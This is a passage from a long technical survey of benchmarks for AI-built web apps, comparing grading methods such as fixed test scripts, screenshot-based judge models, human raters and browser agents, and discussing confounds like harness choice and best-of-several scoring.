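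The correlation doesn't show that self-testing causes success. With only 16 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.90, so its strength is also uncertain. A more capable model may both test more and write better code, in which case it might do nearly as well without the browser. Failure can also reduce testing, because a model that never gets its app to start has nothing to test. Three of the models (GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) couldn't see images in the browser, which made each browser call less useful to them. Models could also use the browser to read documentation, so not every call was a test.

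The comparison of the two GPT-5.2 models is also flawed because Tran and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and GPT-5.2-Codex at "high". When they rebuilt 20 apps at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, scores rose clearly with effort for GPT and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the exception to Opus using the setting only as a guide and adjusting its thinking to the task.

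They also switched off vision for 20 apps. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower without it, and Opus 4.6 Thinking scored about the same. All three still beat the open-weight models (those that anyone can download), so vision explains only part of that gap. These experiments are better evidence of cause than the browser correlation because they compare a model with itself and change one setting. But they cover few apps and only three model families, and the results differed between families.

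Testing is also linked with success in a different kind of task, fixing existing code. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), runs in which the agent tested its work after the last edit had about twice the odds of succeeding, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%. The link appeared for each of three models, with the harness, programming language and length of the run held constant. So it isn't just a result of better models testing more, but a run on an easy task may still be likelier both to reach a final test and to succeed.

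To settle the matter, an experimenter has to give the same model testing tools for some builds and withhold them for others. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes such an experiment, with five combinations of agent and model, 20 apps from WebGen-Bench and four ways of organizing the work. In one of the four, the agent gets tools to start the app, run tests and stop it, along with instructions to keep testing and repairing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the instructions. Vibe Code Bench tells every model to test its app before submitting, so its browser counts partly reflect how well a model follows instructions.

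### A score belongs to a model and its harness

Liu and colleagues wanted each model in WebCraftBench to work at its best and in the way people normally use it, so they ran the two GPT models in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the other 15 in Claude Code, Anthropic's. Reasoning was set to "high", "max" or just "enabled", depending on the model. GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex met 95.4% of the functional criteria, and Kimi K3 in Claude Code met 96.9%. The 1.5-point difference could come from the models, the coding tools or the settings. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, argues that comparing two such scores means comparing whole systems, and the model is only one part of each.

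The harness usually affects scores less than the model does, but it can change the order of closely ranked models. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness around the same model moved its pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly different from zero. Token use varied far more, with up to a 40-fold difference in tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per solved task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found harness effects only for particular pairings of model and harness, and a harness that helped one model could hurt another. A benchmark therefore can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points. The paper also recommends comparing any change of harness with a rerun using the same harness, since scores vary between runs.

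*RefCraft* (2026), a benchmark of websites built from visual references, shows that comparing models in different harnesses can change their ranking. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 each built 32 sites in OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. Depending on the harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 49.2 and 53.0 and Kimi K3 between 43.1 and 49.4. GPT-6 Astra scored higher whenever both models used the same harness. But its lowest score, in OpenCode, was just below Kimi K3's highest, so a table comparing the models in different harnesses could have ranked Kimi K3 first.

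Vibe Code Bench avoids this by running every model in OpenHands. The ranking then shows which model does best in that harness, but it may understate a model that works better in its maker's own tool. Tran and colleagues list the single harness as a limitation. WebCraftBench's approach is closer to what a customer would get, but it is less informative about the models themselves. Either approach is defensible if the published table names the harness, its version and the reasoning setting beside each model. A benchmark with enough budget can run the leading models both ways.

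### Keeping the best of several attempts

App-Bench gives each tool three attempts at an app and keeps the best. Suppose a tool produces an app that deploys (starts and can be opened) half the time, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so at least one deploys 87.5% of the time. In general, a tool that deploys with probability *p* succeeds at least once in three tries with probability

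1 − (1 − *p*)³.

For a tool that deploys 90% of the time, the best-of-three rule raises the success rate only to 99.9%. Unreliable tools therefore gain much more from the rule than reliable ones, which can reverse a ranking. If tool A always scores 60 points, and tool B scores 75 half the time and zero otherwise, B averages only 37.5 on a single try. With the best of three, A still gets 60, but B averages 0.875 × 75 ≈ 65.6 and moves ahead. This matters for App-Bench because AfterQuery found the coding assistants less consistent than the web builders.

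Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that misremembers a library call may make the same mistake every time, and AfterQuery reports that several tools failed all three attempts at the hospital dashboard. Extra attempts then help less than the formula predicts. A user gets the benefit only by paying for three builds and testing all of them.

Other benchmarks measure more closely what a single attempt produces. Zhong and colleagues report the share of apps that are fully correct on the first attempt. Guo and colleagues ran every task three times and averaged the results, counting apps that failed to launch as zero. Averaging takes no more runs than keeping the best one and gives a steadier estimate of how good a single attempt will be. A benchmark can report both figures, and a large gap between them shows that the tool is erratic.

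## Checking the app with fixed tests, screenshots and human testers

Before browser agents became common, benchmark makers used test scripts, judge models that look at screenshots, or human testers to check which features of a model's app worked. These methods are still in use, sometimes alongside an agent, and each suits some kinds of requirement much better than others.

### Fixed tests

A fixed test is a program that performs set actions on an app and compares the result with a set answer. To click a button, the program first has to find it. It does this with a *selector*, a description such as "the element with the text Submit" or "the element with the id display". (An id is a name in the page's code that users don't see.)

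*WebApp1K* (Cui, 2024) applies fixed tests to 1,000 small problems in React. GPT-4o wrote two tests for each problem, one for success and one for failure. In the published example, a user comments on a blog post. The success test finds the text field with the placeholder "Add a comment", types into it and clicks "Submit". It passes if the app makes exactly one call to the server's address for comments and the page shows the words "Comment added successfully". The test intercepts the call and returns a ready-made reply, so no real server is involved.

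This test, like a script that looks for a button labelled "Delete", would fail many good apps, such as one whose button reads "Post" or one that confirms success by showing the new comment under the article. Programmers call such tests brittle because harmless differences make them fail.

WebApp1K avoids these false failures by using the test code as the prompt. The model gets two tests instead of a feature list and must write code that passes them, so every required label and message is in the prompt. This makes the grading fair, but no ordinary user could write such a prompt. The problems were also easy. GPT-4o solved 87% at the first attempt, and a month later *A Case Study of Web App Coding with OpenAI Reasoning Models* (2024) reported 95.2% for o1-preview.

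*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also tests apps with scripts, but its requests are written in words. It has 50 projects of 20 steps, and each step adds a feature to the code from earlier steps. A project has about 72 tests on average, which run in a real browser controlled by a program called Playwright. The requests include the names that the tests need. The calculator project, for example, first requires an input element with the id "display", and later a button with the text "sqrt" to the right of the clear button.

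When a step fails, the model receives the error log and gets one more try. A second failure ends the project, so a single faulty test can greatly lower the score. For example, a model that fails a faulty test twice at step 6 scores 5 out of 20 and never attempts the last 14 steps.

To find faulty tests, Xu and colleagues had a model build each project and inspected the step where it got stuck. The request might be ambiguous, or a test might be too strict or too loose. After changing a test, they checked that both the engineers' solution and the model's corrected code passed it. Checking two solutions helps catch tests that fit only one way of building a feature, because the other solution will often fail them.

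For *FrontendBench*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model build sample pages, then derived a detailed prompt and a test script from each. The prompt identifies the important elements by id or by class, a label that several elements can share. One of the 148 tasks is to build a page of financial products with a drop-down menu for filtering them. The script checks that the page has eight elements of the class "product-card", selects "fund" in the menu with the id "category-select-id", and checks that there are now two.

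This test can be wrong in both directions, even if the model uses every prescribed name:

- It doesn't check which cards remain, so a broken filter that leaves any two cards passes.
- It counts every card in the page's code, visible or not. A page that hides the other six cards instead of removing them looks right to the user and fails.
- Its command for choosing an option works only on the browser's standard menu, so a custom-built menu fails too.

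Exact comparison is also the main strength of scripts. Another task asks for a converter to Base64, a way of writing data in plain letters and digits. One model's converter handled English but returned nothing for Chinese. The script tried both languages and caught the fault, which a person typing only English would have missed. Scripts are also fast, and the runs that Zhu and colleagues show took about three to ten seconds. Most of the effort goes into writing and correcting the tests.

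Zhu and colleagues also had experienced developers grade the apps built by four models. An app passed if every requested function worked and the page looked sound. The scripts' verdicts matched the developers' 90.5% of the time. If we take the developers' verdicts as correct, we can also calculate from the published percentages how many apps the scripts wrongly passed and how many they wrongly failed.

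| Model | Passed by scripts (of 148) | Passed by developers | False failures | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 123 | 124 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 111 | 100 | 2 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 118 | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99 | 101 | 7 | 5 |

The scripts' errors nearly cancel out for two of the models but not for the other two, so DeepSeek-R1 ranks second in the scripts' results and last in the developers'. Some of its false passes may be apps that worked but looked wrong, since the scripts could hardly check appearance. Agreement would probably also be lower than 90.5% on new models, because the team repeatedly revised the prompts and tests until the scripts and developers agreed well.

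### The price of prescribed names

Test hooks are names that exist only so that a test can find an element. They remove most false failures caused by labels, but they also change what the benchmark measures. Users wouldn't normally ask for a menu with the id "category-select-id". Including such names turns the prompt into a technical specification and reveals which parts the page should have. A model that builds a working filter but omits the id gets no credit, so the score partly reflects how carefully the model copies names.

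HTMLBench, a suite of 400 single-page tasks released with *HTMLCure* (2026), tries to use test scripts without such hooks. The model sees only the user's request, and each hidden check must follow from that request and concern something observable in the browser. *WebWorld* (2026), a later paper that uses HTMLBench, reports that the suite's 6,000 checks also avoid selectors tied to a particular framework. The checks can click, type, resize the window, or test whether the screen has changed after an action.

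A script that relies on fewer details of the page can usually confirm less about it. The last kind of check, which looks for a change on the screen, accepts almost any design, but it is weak evidence because an error message also changes the screen.

### Screenshots and a judge model

A judge model can assess screenshots of an app without being told what its buttons are called. *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, applies this idea to 1,825 requests for games, simulations, management systems, drawings and other visual work. Each model answers each request once, with code. A program opens the result in a browser and takes three screenshots. The judge model then scores the answer out of 100, using the request, the full answer including the code, the screenshots and a checklist.

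The paper's main text describes screenshots taken before, during and after a scripted interaction, but its limitations section describes them as taken at fixed intervals. The difference matters for functional correctness, because screenshots at fixed intervals can capture an animation that runs by itself but can't show whether a button works if nobody presses it. A script that presses buttons still has to find the right one on an unfamiliar page.

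Hunyuan-Turbos, one of Tencent's own language models, drafted the checklists, and people refined them. Each checklist has ten items, worth up to ten points each. The drafting instructions include a sample checklist for an online chess game. The model must adapt the first four items to the new request and keep the other six close to the sample. In the sample, the first item gives no points if the core interaction is missing, five for basic movement of the pieces and ten for the complete rules, including castling.

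The six general items cover robustness, surprising extras, redundant features, code quality, visual design and smooth interaction. An app could therefore have every requested feature and still lose a large share of its points, so the total does not measure functional correctness. The judge also cannot check some criteria from three still images. For instance, the sample item on smoothness requires a response within 100 milliseconds of a click, which the judge has to infer from the code or guess.

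To compare the judge with people, the team had several front-end engineers score the work of six models on 280 requests, without seeing the judge's scores. For each of the 15 possible pairs of answers to a request, the team checked whether the judge and the engineers preferred the same answer. They would agree half the time by chance.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received as judge, besides the request | Pairs on which it agreed with the engineers |
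|---|---|
| Code and several screenshots | 90.95% |
| Code and one screenshot | 87.10% |
| Code only | 79.06% |
| Several screenshots only | 74.94% |

Screenshots clearly help, but the judge did better with the code alone than with the screenshots alone. This is a little worrying for a benchmark of working apps, because a judge that relies on the code is likely to wrongly pass a feature that exists in the code but that users can't reach, unless the screenshots happen to show the fault.

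*ArtifactsBench* also compared its ranking of models with that of WebDev Arena, a site where people vote between two generated web apps. Its measure of agreement was based on how many places each model moves from one ranking to the other, with 100% for identical rankings. *ArtifactsBench* reached 94.4% and Web-Bench 69.4%. The team concluded that its method better reflects what users care about. That may be true, but voters can prefer an app for its looks, while Web-Bench tests functions, so the result is not evidence that screenshots are better than scripts at showing whether features work.

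The top of the ranking depends on the judge. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own apps 56.79 points and those of Claude 4.0 Sonnet 55.76. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge, Claude led by 78.86 to 71.01. Gemini may have favoured its own work, but Qwen may be the poorer judge, since it agreed with the engineers on only 71.34% of pairs. Either way, scores from different judges are not comparable.

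The team notes that a few images may not capture long workflows or the physics of games. Three pictures of a single session also can't show whether data survive a reload, another user receives a message, a sound plays or an object follows the mouse smoothly. Models tended to score lowest on the most interactive tasks. Those apps are probably harder to build, but the judge also has the least evidence about them, so the low scores could partly come from the method. *HTMLCure* considers screenshots and layout checks reasonably good for static pages.

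### Human testers

Human testers don't need selectors or screenshots, and they can adapt to an unexpected layout. App-Bench used two experienced developers as testers. In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025) instead recruited members of the public through a survey platform to compare three app builders, Replit, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio. In September 2025, each tool built one app for each of 96 prompts, for a total of 288. Quome, which funded the study, hosted all the apps on its own service.

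A rater first used one app to do a small task. For a medicine tracker, the task was to add Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, for 9:00 AM. The rater reported whether the app had appeared on the screen and scored its clarity and ease of use from 1 to 5. The rater then did the same with an app built by a second tool, saw both apps side by side and compared them on looks, suitability of the design, ease of use and trust.

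Many answers were unusable. The team dropped people who spent less than 12.5 minutes on the survey or completed 20 or more comparisons. It also gave everyone a trial round with Wikipedia's front page and a page that fails to load, and removed those who didn't correctly report which one had appeared. This left 205 of 828 participants. (The paper's text gives the number of recruits as 282, but its table of exclusions starts from 828.) The remaining participants made 1,986 comparisons, but both apps appeared in only 1,071 of them.

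| | Firebase Studio | Bolt | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, rated alone (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.81 | 3.85 |
| Ease of use, comparisons won | 42.5% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| Trust, comparisons won | 41.2% | 29.2% | 22.7% |

Firebase came last for ease of use when people rated the apps one at a time, and first when they saw two together. It scored significantly below Bolt in the first kind of rating and significantly above it in the second. Ortiz and colleagues conclude that raters struggle without a point of comparison and that only side-by-side ratings are reliable. But a more sensitive method would show the same difference more clearly, not reverse it. Raters answered the side-by-side question after finishing the tasks, and Firebase also won on looks, so the more attractive app may have seemed easier in hindsight, though the study can't show whether this explains the reversal.

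The published questions didn't cover whether the medicine had ended up in the list. The study therefore measures how easy an app seemed, which is useful but doesn't show whether the app worked correctly. The comparisons also left out apps that never appeared, so they didn't penalize unreliable tools. An automated check found 84.4% of Firebase's apps running, but participants reported seeing them only 68.2% of the time, perhaps because some loaded slowly. People can notice such faults when a simple script misses them.

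Testers give more useful answers to definite yes-or-no questions, such as whether the medicine is still there after a reload. If two testers disagree, somebody can reopen the app and check. App-Bench used roughly this kind of question, and answering them takes a lot of time. If each of its 4,530 judgements took a minute, each developer spent about 75 hours, and each additional tool would take another seven and a half. Anyone repeating the work a year later would also need new testers, who might be stricter or less patient, whereas a saved script applies the same rule every time.

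### Choosing a method for each requirement

One prompt from Ortiz and colleagues asks for a pill reminder that works for a single session. The user enters a medicine and a time and presses "Set Reminder". The prompt specifies the field labels and message wording because the user will see them. A script can use the labels as selectors, and the prompt still reads quite naturally. Its requirements are best split between fixed tests, screenshots and human testers.

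| Requirement | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmation shows the medicine and the time | Fixed test | Fill in the labelled fields, press the button and compare the message with the values entered. |
| A dialog box opens at the chosen time | Fixed test | Move a simulated clock forward and read the dialog. A screenshot of the page would not include it. |
| Reloading the page clears everything | Fixed test | Reload, then search the page and the browser's storage for the medicine. |
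| The layout is a single centred column | Screenshots | Give the judge images at desktop and phone width. |
| Elderly people can use it without instructions | Human testers | Ask older people who have never seen it to set a reminder, and record whether they succeed. |

Scripts should run first and check every requirement that has an exact answer, because they take few enough resources to run on every app. HTMLBench similarly uses scripts to check functions and a judge model to score only the visual design. People are most useful for giving impressions and for rechecking a sample of the scripts' verdicts, including passes, since DeepSeek-R1's errors on FrontendBench were mostly false passes.

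Another prompt in the same study is for a digital pillbox and leaves the layout and the way of adding medicines to the builder. The requirement that the list survive closing the app is exact, but a fixed script can't find where to type the first medicine. A person or a browser agent can find it by looking at the screen.

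## Checking the app with a browser agent

A browser agent can navigate an unfamiliar app, but it can also overlook a button or misread a date, so a failed check doesn't always mean the app is broken. Some suites give the agent fixed steps, while others let it explore freely. This choice affects which features the agent tries and how often its mistakes count as app failures.

### The loop

Most of these suites grade an app in roughly the same loop:

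1. The grader starts the app and confirms that the page loads.
2. It opens a fresh browser session.
3. The agent reads the current page.
4. The agent takes one action, such as clicking a button or filling in a field.
5. It compares the new page with the expected result and goes back to step 3 if there is more to do.
6. The grader saves the evidence, such as screenshots and a log of the actions.
7. The agent or a separate judge model gives the verdict.

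Vibe Code Bench runs each workflow in its own session, with account names and data that no other workflow uses, so a post left behind by one workflow can't affect the next.

Small differences in the loop can change a verdict. Agents read a page as text, as an image or as both. The text comes from the DOM, the browser's live record of every element on the page. *WebRISE* gives its agent a numbered list of the page's controls and fields, which the grader renumbers after every action. Liu and colleagues first show their agent a simplified copy of the DOM, then only what has changed. Text gives exact labels and values, but it may not show that one element covers another or that a highlight is too pale to see.

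Agents also differ in how they operate the app. The MiniAppBench agent clicks and types by running code inside the page, which makes its actions precise and repeatable. But code can press a button that no user could reach. In the App-Bench app where one element covered almost the entire interface, a click sent by code could still trigger the button underneath and produce a false pass. The Cookie-Bench agent moves the mouse gradually, types at a natural pace and pauses between actions, because some menus and draggable controls respond differently to instant input.

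A model also needs time to choose its next action, and a page with a timer or an animation keeps changing in the meantime. Yang and colleagues pause the app while the model chooses, so the agent acts on the same page it saw.

### Written checks

The simplest way to steer an agent is to write down what it must do and what should happen. *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 requests for websites and 647 checks, four to 11 per site, each pairing a task with an expected result. One request is for a platform where people list their skills and look for others. In one of its checks, the agent searches for a user with a specific skill, and the results should show users who have it.

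The agent, WebVoyager, runs on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. It tries the task as a user would, several times if necessary, and answers YES if the site fully achieved the expected result, PARTIAL if it achieved some of it, and NO if it achieved none. It may interact with the site at most 15 times per check. If it reaches that limit, another prompt makes it choose one of the same three answers. It has no answer for a feature it could not test, so an agent that spends all 15 interactions looking for the search box will probably answer NO.

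Only 339 of the 647 checks test functions, while 186 test the display of data and 122 test design, such as whether the site uses the requested colours. Sites that Claude 3.5 Sonnet built with the tool Bolt.diy scored 52.0% on design checks, 17.1% on functional checks and 26.4% overall. The score on functional checks alone is therefore a better measure of functional correctness than the overall score.

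In Vibe Code Bench, each workflow has about ten substeps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries them out in a browser, using an open-source tool called Browser Use, and marks each one as passed or failed. It has up to 100 steps per workflow, or nine to ten per substep. If it times out without returning a result, the whole workflow fails, even if some substeps had already worked. The agent doesn't plan its own tests, so every model's app is tested on the same workflows.

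Tran and colleagues put the cost of checking an app with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent at $1.48 per workflow, or about $700 for the 473 workflows in the test set. Lu and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a minute per check and would cost about $35 an hour. At that wage, $1.48 pays for about two and a half minutes of work. A person would probably need longer than that for ten substeps, so the agent is cheaper, but perhaps not by much.

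Replacing the agent doesn't change the written checks, but it may change the verdicts. *WebViSE* (2026), a paper on training models to build websites, used Seed2.0 Lite to operate the browser and GPT-5.4 to give the verdicts on WebGen-Bench. It also used Seed2.0 Lite to explore the apps in Cookie-Bench, whereas *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an agent called UI-TARS for that suite's games. Scores from two papers can therefore differ because the graders differ, even if the tasks and checks are identical.

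### A reference and the source code

In *MiniAppBench*, the agent receives the user's request, a reference for it, the app's complete source code and the running app. The agent uses the reference as a guide but judges the app by whether it does what the user asked. The agent gives one score for how well the app meets the user's goal, one for its structure and code, and one for its behaviour in use, including how it handles odd inputs such as a task entered with no name.

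The paper illustrates the method with a request for an app about universal gravitation. The generated app shows a falling apple and scores 0.9 out of 1 for both its goal and its structure. But the agent finds in the code that the formula for the apple's motion breaks the laws of physics, an error that a person watching the apple fall might not notice. The apple also disappears when the agent clicks repeatedly. The app scores 0.3 for behaviour.

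The team tested what each source of information contributes, using 183 apps that people had already graded. The complete method matched the human grades 89.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 70.7% without the source code, 66.5% without the browser and 60.1% without the reference. The reference mattered most, even though it doesn't decide the verdict. The source code may matter less in other suites, because MiniAppBench's tasks depend on real-world principles, which are often easier to check in the code than on the screen.

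Knowing the request can also make an agent too generous, because it tends to see what it expects. On 55 tasks that mainly asked for graphics, the team had the agent assess the app before seeing the request. For apps by Gemini 3 Pro, false passes fell from eight to two while false failures rose from two to six, which raised accuracy from 81.8% to 85.5%.

### State contracts

A check that covers only one action and its immediate result can miss faults elsewhere on the page. For example, a user on page 3 of a shop's product list might turn on a filter that leaves four products. The app should return to page 1. If it stays on page 3, the user sees an empty list even though the filter works.

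WebRISE covers such cases with a contract for each task. The contract lists the *states* the app can be in, such as "unfiltered list, page 3", and the *transitions* between them that a user can cause. Each transition has assertions about what must change on the page, and the contract links every requirement to the assertions that test it. Some requirements come from the user, and others are unstated conventions, such as going back to page 1 after filtering or updating a total when the user deletes an item. The 442 tasks have 5,495 transitions in total.

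The grader tests one transition at a time:

1. It repeats actions that worked earlier to bring the app back to the starting state.
2. It checks that the conditions for the test hold and takes a screenshot.
3. It gives the agent a goal in plain language and logs changes in the DOM while the agent works towards it.
4. It waits briefly and takes another screenshot.
5. It compares the log and the two screenshots with the assertions.

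The log records events that a screenshot would miss, such as a "Saving" message that appears for half a second. The agent decides how to reach the goal, so the contract doesn't depend on the position or name of a button.

Each transition ends as PASS, FAIL, BLOCKED or SKIPPED. SKIPPED means the grader could not return the app to the starting state. BLOCKED apparently covers runs where the agent could not finish the interaction. These labels help with diagnosis, but only PASS adds to the score, so a blocked transition hurts a model's score as much as a failed one.

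WebRISE tests its method on 25 faults planted in otherwise working pages, all of them in how the page keeps track of its state. The contracts caught 16. Checks in the style of WebGen-Bench caught eight under a broad reading of the expected results and only one under a strict reading. The comparison probably favours WebRISE, since the planted faults are exactly the kind that the contracts are meant to catch, but the contracts still missed nine.

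### Triggering every control

*I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called a probe, instead of a language model, to operate the app. Its 201 tasks ask for apps that demonstrate ideas from scientific papers. The probe lists every button, slider and input field in the DOM, then clicks, moves or fills in each one and records whether the DOM changes. The paper calls the result the *interaction rate* and compares it with the *build success rate*, the share of apps that compile. The ranges below run from each model's lowest to its highest result across five subject areas.

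| Model | Build success rate | Interaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.6–100% | 47.8–66.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97.5–100% | 30.5–51.9% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 93.3–100% | 12.0–19.2% |

Nearly all of these apps compile, but a much smaller share of their controls respond. The models wrote each app in a single pass without tools, so they could not test the controls.

The paper's formula defines the interaction rate as the share of all tasks for which at least one action changes the page. The published figures can't follow that formula, because an app that doesn't compile can't respond to anything. On the biology tasks, 48.8% of Qwen-3-Max's apps compiled, yet its interaction rate was 54.5%. The figures more likely give the share of controls or actions that work in the apps that compiled, which also fits the team's remark that only a fraction of the controls respond.

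The probe follows fixed rules, so it doesn't skip any control it has listed. But, like HTMLBench's check for any change on the screen, it counts an error message as a response. It can also miss a correct response. Many charts and simulations draw on a canvas, an area whose contents are not part of the DOM, so the probe detects nothing when a slider redraws the canvas without changing any text. Dai and colleagues partly make up for this by having a judge model score screenshots from the probe's session.

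### Exploring before scoring

Cookie-Bench gives the agent only the request as a guide to what the app should do, with no checklist, reference or contract. A judge model first looks at a screenshot, the source code and any error messages, and gives provisional scores for functionality and appearance. The agent then explores the app and describes what happened without judging it, while the grader records video, sound and screenshots. Finally, a judge model reviews the whole record and revises the scores.

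One request was for a game like Super Mario. The judge first gave Claude Opus 4.7's version 8.0 out of 8 for functionality because the code contained all the required mechanics. During play, the character could not jump far enough to clear the first gap, so the judge lowered the score to 7.0. One point may be too small a deduction for a fault that stops the player so early.

Yang and colleagues delay scoring because an early verdict could influence how a judge sees everything that follows. When they had the judge score each step as it happened, agreement with human preferences fell from 61.6% to 40.6%, a larger drop than when they withheld the video or the initial scores.

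WebCraftBench also keeps exploration apart from scoring, but it measures how much of the app's code the agent has run. Before the test, a program adds a counter to every statement in the app's JavaScript. The agent then explores the app like a software tester, trying boundary cases as well, for up to 100 steps. It sees neither the code nor the acceptance criteria. If three actions in a row run no new code, another model reads the code that has not run and suggests in plain language what to try next.

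The grader then merges near-identical pages into a map of the app's states. A judge model searches the map, the action log and the saved pages for evidence on each criterion. It decides whether the app meets the criterion and must cite the evidence for its decision.

The suggestions helped a little. Liu and colleagues compared exploration with and without them on 360 apps built by Claude Opus 5. Median function coverage, the share of an app's functions that ran at least once, rose from 91.9% to 94.3%. The number of apps below 90% fell from 139 to 99, but the number below 70% fell only from 17 to 15. The team inspected the lowest group and found mostly apps with a fault that blocked further exploration, such as an entry page that immediately shows an error. Low coverage can therefore result from a broken app as well as a poor tester.

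The experiment measured coverage, not verdicts, so it doesn't show how many false failures the suggestions prevented. Running a function also doesn't prove that it works. And because a feature the model never wrote has no code to go unused, coverage can't be used to detect that it is missing.

### Three failed runs of one check

The date-range check for App-Bench's stock chart shows how these designs handle a failure. Suppose the chart runs from January to June, and an agent tries to select roughly the middle third of it in three generated apps:

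- *Missing feature.* The chart is only a picture of the price. The agent drags across it, clicks on two dates and looks for handles, but nothing happens. The verdict "failed" is correct.
- *Hidden control.* A small icon above the chart switches on selection. Until the user clicks it, dragging moves the chart sideways. The agent drags several times, tries the zoom buttons and runs out of steps. The verdict is a false failure, at least if an ordinary user would have tried the icon.
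- *Misread dates.* The agent selects 4 March to 5 May. The app shades the period and displays "04/03 – 05/05", with the day first. The agent reads the start as 3 April and decides that the app is a month out. This is also a false failure.

WebGen-Bench would record NO for all three apps, and Vibe Code Bench would record a failed substep. The other designs give the grader more information.

| What steers the agent | Missing feature or hidden control? | Misread dates |
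|---|---|---|
| Written checks | Both get the same verdict. | The error stands unless somebody reviews the evidence. |
| Reference and source code | The code shows whether the app has a selection mode. | The code can show that the day comes first. |
| State contract | Neither app reaches the required state. | The log shows that a selection appeared, which casts doubt on the verdict. |
| Every control in turn | The probe may press the icon but doesn't know its purpose. | The probe never reads the dates. |
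| Free exploration | The judge can look in the source code, but treats a failure on video as definite. | The judge sees the recording and may correct the error. |
| Exploration with code coverage | Unused selection code can lead the agent to the icon. | The judge reviews the record and must cite evidence. |

Code coverage and source code are most useful for telling whether a feature is missing or only hidden. But an app may contain the code for a selection feature whose icon is broken, so the grader should use the code only to decide where to look. The feature should pass only if the agent gets it to work in the browser.

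The misread dates are a different problem, because the agent has already found the feature. A second judge can help if it works from the saved page, but it may make the same mistake. The benchmark's maker can prevent this error by naming the dates in the check and accepting either order of day and month.

Both kinds of false failure happen in practice. *From Runnable to Shippable* tested an agent on ten correct and ten deliberately broken small apps, with two checks per app. The agent never passed a broken app, but it wrongly failed correct apps in five of 20 checks. In three of those, it wrote a selector that matched nothing on the page and timed out. In the other two, it found the feature but read the expected result too strictly. For example, it failed a registration form because the confirmation message was worded differently from the check. Twenty checks are too few for a reliable rate.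 This agent also writes test code, so one that clicks through the page may make other mistakes.

Larger suites rarely report how many failures come from the grader. Tran and colleagues looked at apps that had started and attributed 46.7% of their failed workflows to missing features and 20.4% to problems with signing up, logging in or user roles. They had no category for agent errors, though 10.2% of the failures were classed as "other". An agent that never finds a feature would probably report it as missing, so the 46.7% may include some features that existed but that the agent didn't find.

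Benchmark makers can at least rule out checks that their agent can't perform on any app. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) keeps a page only if the agent completed every listed action on its reference version, which left 103 pages with 871 actions. WebRISE keeps a task only if its agent and contract work reliably on a model solution. These filters show that the agent can perform an action on one layout, but the app being graded may have the same control somewhere else.

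A better set of verdicts would also include "not found". The grader could rerun checks that get this verdict with a hint from the source code. If the agent then finds the control and it works, the feature exists but is hard to find, and the benchmark can report it separately from missing features.

### What each approach overlooks

Written checks miss behaviour that nobody listed. If selecting dates on the stock chart also empties the news feed, the date-range check still passes, and the fault goes unnoticed unless a later substep uses the feed. An agent that is free to look around may notice it, as MiniAppBench's agent did when the apple disappeared. WebRISE's unstated requirements cover more than the user's list, but only what the contract's writers thought of.

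An agent that explores freely may miss behaviour on the feature list. Cookie-Bench instructs its agent to test the main functions first, try three to five of many similar elements and skip extreme inputs. An agent following these instructions would probably never type the 281 characters needed to test Zeeter's limit on post length. The agent must also assume that logins, databases, file uploads and payments work, so it can't check much of what App-Bench and Vibe Code Bench test. This makes sense for a suite of front-end apps, but an app with a fake login can still get a high score.

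The suites also treat gaps in the exploration differently. Cookie-Bench's judge must not assume that a feature is broken because the agent didn't try it, so gaps tend to favour the app. WebCraftBench's judge must cite runtime evidence for every decision, and a feature the agent never reached leaves no evidence that it works, so gaps are more likely to count against the app.

The step limit affects how many gaps there are. WebCraftBench allows 100 steps for a whole app, even for the request with 77 criteria. Vibe Code Bench allows 100 steps for each workflow, or up to about 960 for an average app. The two limits aren't strictly comparable, because one action in free exploration can serve several criteria, but 100 steps can easily be too few for a long feature list.

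For a benchmark based on feature lists, written checks should produce the score, because they ensure that the agent at least attempts every listed feature on every app. Free exploration is more useful as a supplement, to find faults that the list doesn't cover. If a fault turns up in several models' apps, the benchmark's maker can add the missing requirement to the next version of the prompt and write a check for it.

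## Checking dashboards and games

A browser agent that has found the right control still has to decide whether the app responded correctly. This is easy on many pages, where the agent can check, for example, whether a new post appears in the list. On a dashboard, the response is a number or a chart that looks much the same whether it is right or wrong. In a game, the response may last a fraction of a second, depend on chance, or come only after several minutes of skilful play.

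### Charts that look right

*DEEPCHART* (2026), a benchmark of data-science charts, found that models often extract or compute numbers wrongly and then draw a plausible chart from them. It calls these errors "hidden hallucinations" because a grader who looks only at the finished chart can't see them.

Filters add more ways to go wrong. Suppose a sales dashboard has this data:

| Month | Region | Sales |
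|---|---|---|
| January | North | 100 |
| January | South | 50 |
| February | North | 80 |
| February | South | 20 |

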